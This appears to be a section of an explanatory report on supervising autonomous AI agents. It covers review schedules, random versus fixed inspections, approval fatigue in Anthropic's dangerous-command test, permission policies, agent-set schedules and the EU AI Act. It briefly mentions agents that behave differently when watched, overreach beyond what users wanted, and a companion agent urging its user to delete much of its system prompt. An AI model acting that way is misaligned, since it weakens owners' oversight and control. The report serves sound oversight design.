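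People can use the square-root rule to decide how often to review each agent. If an agent develops a serious fault once every 100 days on average, each day the fault goes unnoticed costs $20, and each review costs $10 of someone's time, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 10 ÷ (0.01 × 20)) = 10 days. With 50 agents, that means five reviews a day.

#### Regular or surprise inspections

The rule assumes that the timing of reviews doesn't affect how often faults occur. Economists have studied cases where it does, because people may work less carefully if they know no inspection is due.

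In one model, an inspector can't see whether a worker is working or shirking, and commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect. Each inspection reveals any past shirking, and if there was any, the inspector ends the project. If effort mainly brings a breakthrough closer, as in research, inspecting at equal intervals keeps the worker working with the least inspection. If effort mainly prevents a breakdown, as in maintenance, inspections should be random, with the same chance of one at every moment.

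Random inspection dates suit maintenance because neglect may end the project before a distant inspection takes place, which makes that inspection a weak deterrent. Suppose the deterrent effect shrinks at a rate of 20% for each day until the inspection, and the inspector's expected cost shrinks at a rate of 5%. Replacing a certain inspection on day 10 with an equal chance of day 5 or day 15 then raises the expected cost by 3% and the deterrent effect by 54%. In research the rates are reversed, because honest work may end the project early with a breakthrough, so randomizing raises the expected cost by 54% and the deterrent effect by only 3%.

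If inspections can miss past shirking, a second one soon after will probably miss it too, which favours spacing them out. Random timing is then best only if effort reduces breakdowns enough, and even then a period without inspections should follow each one.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, found a similar pattern in a different model. A firm's quality changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Customers pay according to the firm's reputation, and only a regulator's inspections reveal its true quality. The regulator should inspect at fixed times if it mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. Random inspections are better when the main aim is to encourage effort, because the firm can never rule out an inspection soon.

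When both matter, the regulator should combine scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, each firm is exempt for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately, and the rest each face the same chance of inspection at every moment.

An overseer with 50 agents could leave each one alone for six days after a review, then review half of those whose six days are up. Each of the others would then have a one-in-eight chance of review each day. The average gap between reviews is 6 + ½ × 8 = 10 days, so the overseer still makes five reviews a day, but after the first six days nobody can predict exactly when an agent will be reviewed.

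Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that US nursing homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern. They estimate that making the timing unpredictable could increase effort as much as conducting 12% more inspections would, while the inspections would provide only slightly less information.

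These models all assume that the party being inspected responds to incentives. A language-model agent doesn't lose wages when it fails a review, and it may not know when reviews happen. If its behaviour doesn't depend on reviews, they only provide information, which favours regular timing. Surprise matters more if the agent behaves differently when it expects someone to look, or if an outsider is trying to exploit it between reviews. Selecting records at random is useful in any case, because an overseer who always reads the morning's runs will miss a fault that occurs only at night.

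### When approval becomes a habit

An overseer can require the agent to ask before it acts instead of reading records afterwards, but people tire of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

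Having people check the classifier's decisions would have added little. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases, which the study did not test. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

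*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of automation. Participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user wanted. In the first group of 94, case-by-case approval blocked about six percentage points more overreach than automated review, though the difference may be due to chance. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 points less than case-by-case approval, but only 16 people wrote rules, and the plausible range is 10 to 40 points. Even when code enforces an owner's rules for a self-starting agent, the rules may not be strict enough.

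Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the effects clear. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A request to create a timer is also hard to judge unless it includes what the agent will be allowed to do each time it wakes.

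As they gain experience, many people stop approving each action and supervise the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. A person has to be present to interrupt an agent, and often no one is there when an agent wakes itself.

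*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers attentive, including rotating them between tasks, adding deliberate friction before an approval, and watching for a rise in acceptance rates as a reviewer tires. An organisation could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a harmless test case to measure how much its reviewers notice. Salerno and colleagues add that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. For example, an owner who has approved ten night-time checks has not necessarily agreed to one every night.

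### Who should control the schedule

Some developers leave much of the schedule to the agent. Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents partly to newer models that are more reliable at "knowing when to check in". In *Right on Schedule*, Amp announces that its coding agents can set their own schedules and wake themselves up. A capable model can account for things a fixed timer can't, such as a report due at 13:40. But repeated trials of the same agent can go very differently, as they did in ReLiveGym, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone.

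Paperclip's developers argue that agents should work in separate cycles, called heartbeats, each with a clear start, a clear end and its own record. They say an agent that runs continuously is hard to pause or audit and can easily get stuck in a loop, while heartbeats make it "controllable". Paperclip also lets people and events start a run, so the cycles don't have to be equally spaced. Good records make it easier to find the cause of a bad action, but they don't prevent one.

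As a compromise, the agent could propose changes to its schedule but not make them alone. Miru already handles messages this way, with the model proposing each one and code determining whether to deliver it. The harness could automatically accept any wake-up time within the owner's limits and refer only unusual requests to a person. If that person had to review every request, they would soon approve them out of habit.

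The limits have to cover waking too rarely as well as waking too often. A rule that required approval only for extra wake-ups would not have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sleeping through three weeks of daily digests. An agent may also persuade its user to loosen the limits. Feng and colleagues interviewed a companion user who deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that govern the agent, at the agent's "strong suggestion".

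ReLiveGym's scheduled jobs come closest to testing this compromise. Agents could add to the jobs but not remove them, and the jobs helped mainly with routine work.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires oversight and logging for "high-risk" systems, which include those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only sorts its owner's inbox would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

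Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs for the 50 agents above would contain about 440,000 records. The Act doesn't mention wake-ups or silent checks, but it requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, and a missed check could be one of them.

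Most of these duties were originally due to apply under the Act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery. Organisations need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbots. Feng and colleagues note that such laws focus largely on making sure users know they are talking to an AI, which the people they interviewed already knew. For companions that wake themselves, the researchers consider it more important that users can inspect and enforce the settings that determine what the agent stores, when it may contact them and whether it must respect a refusal.
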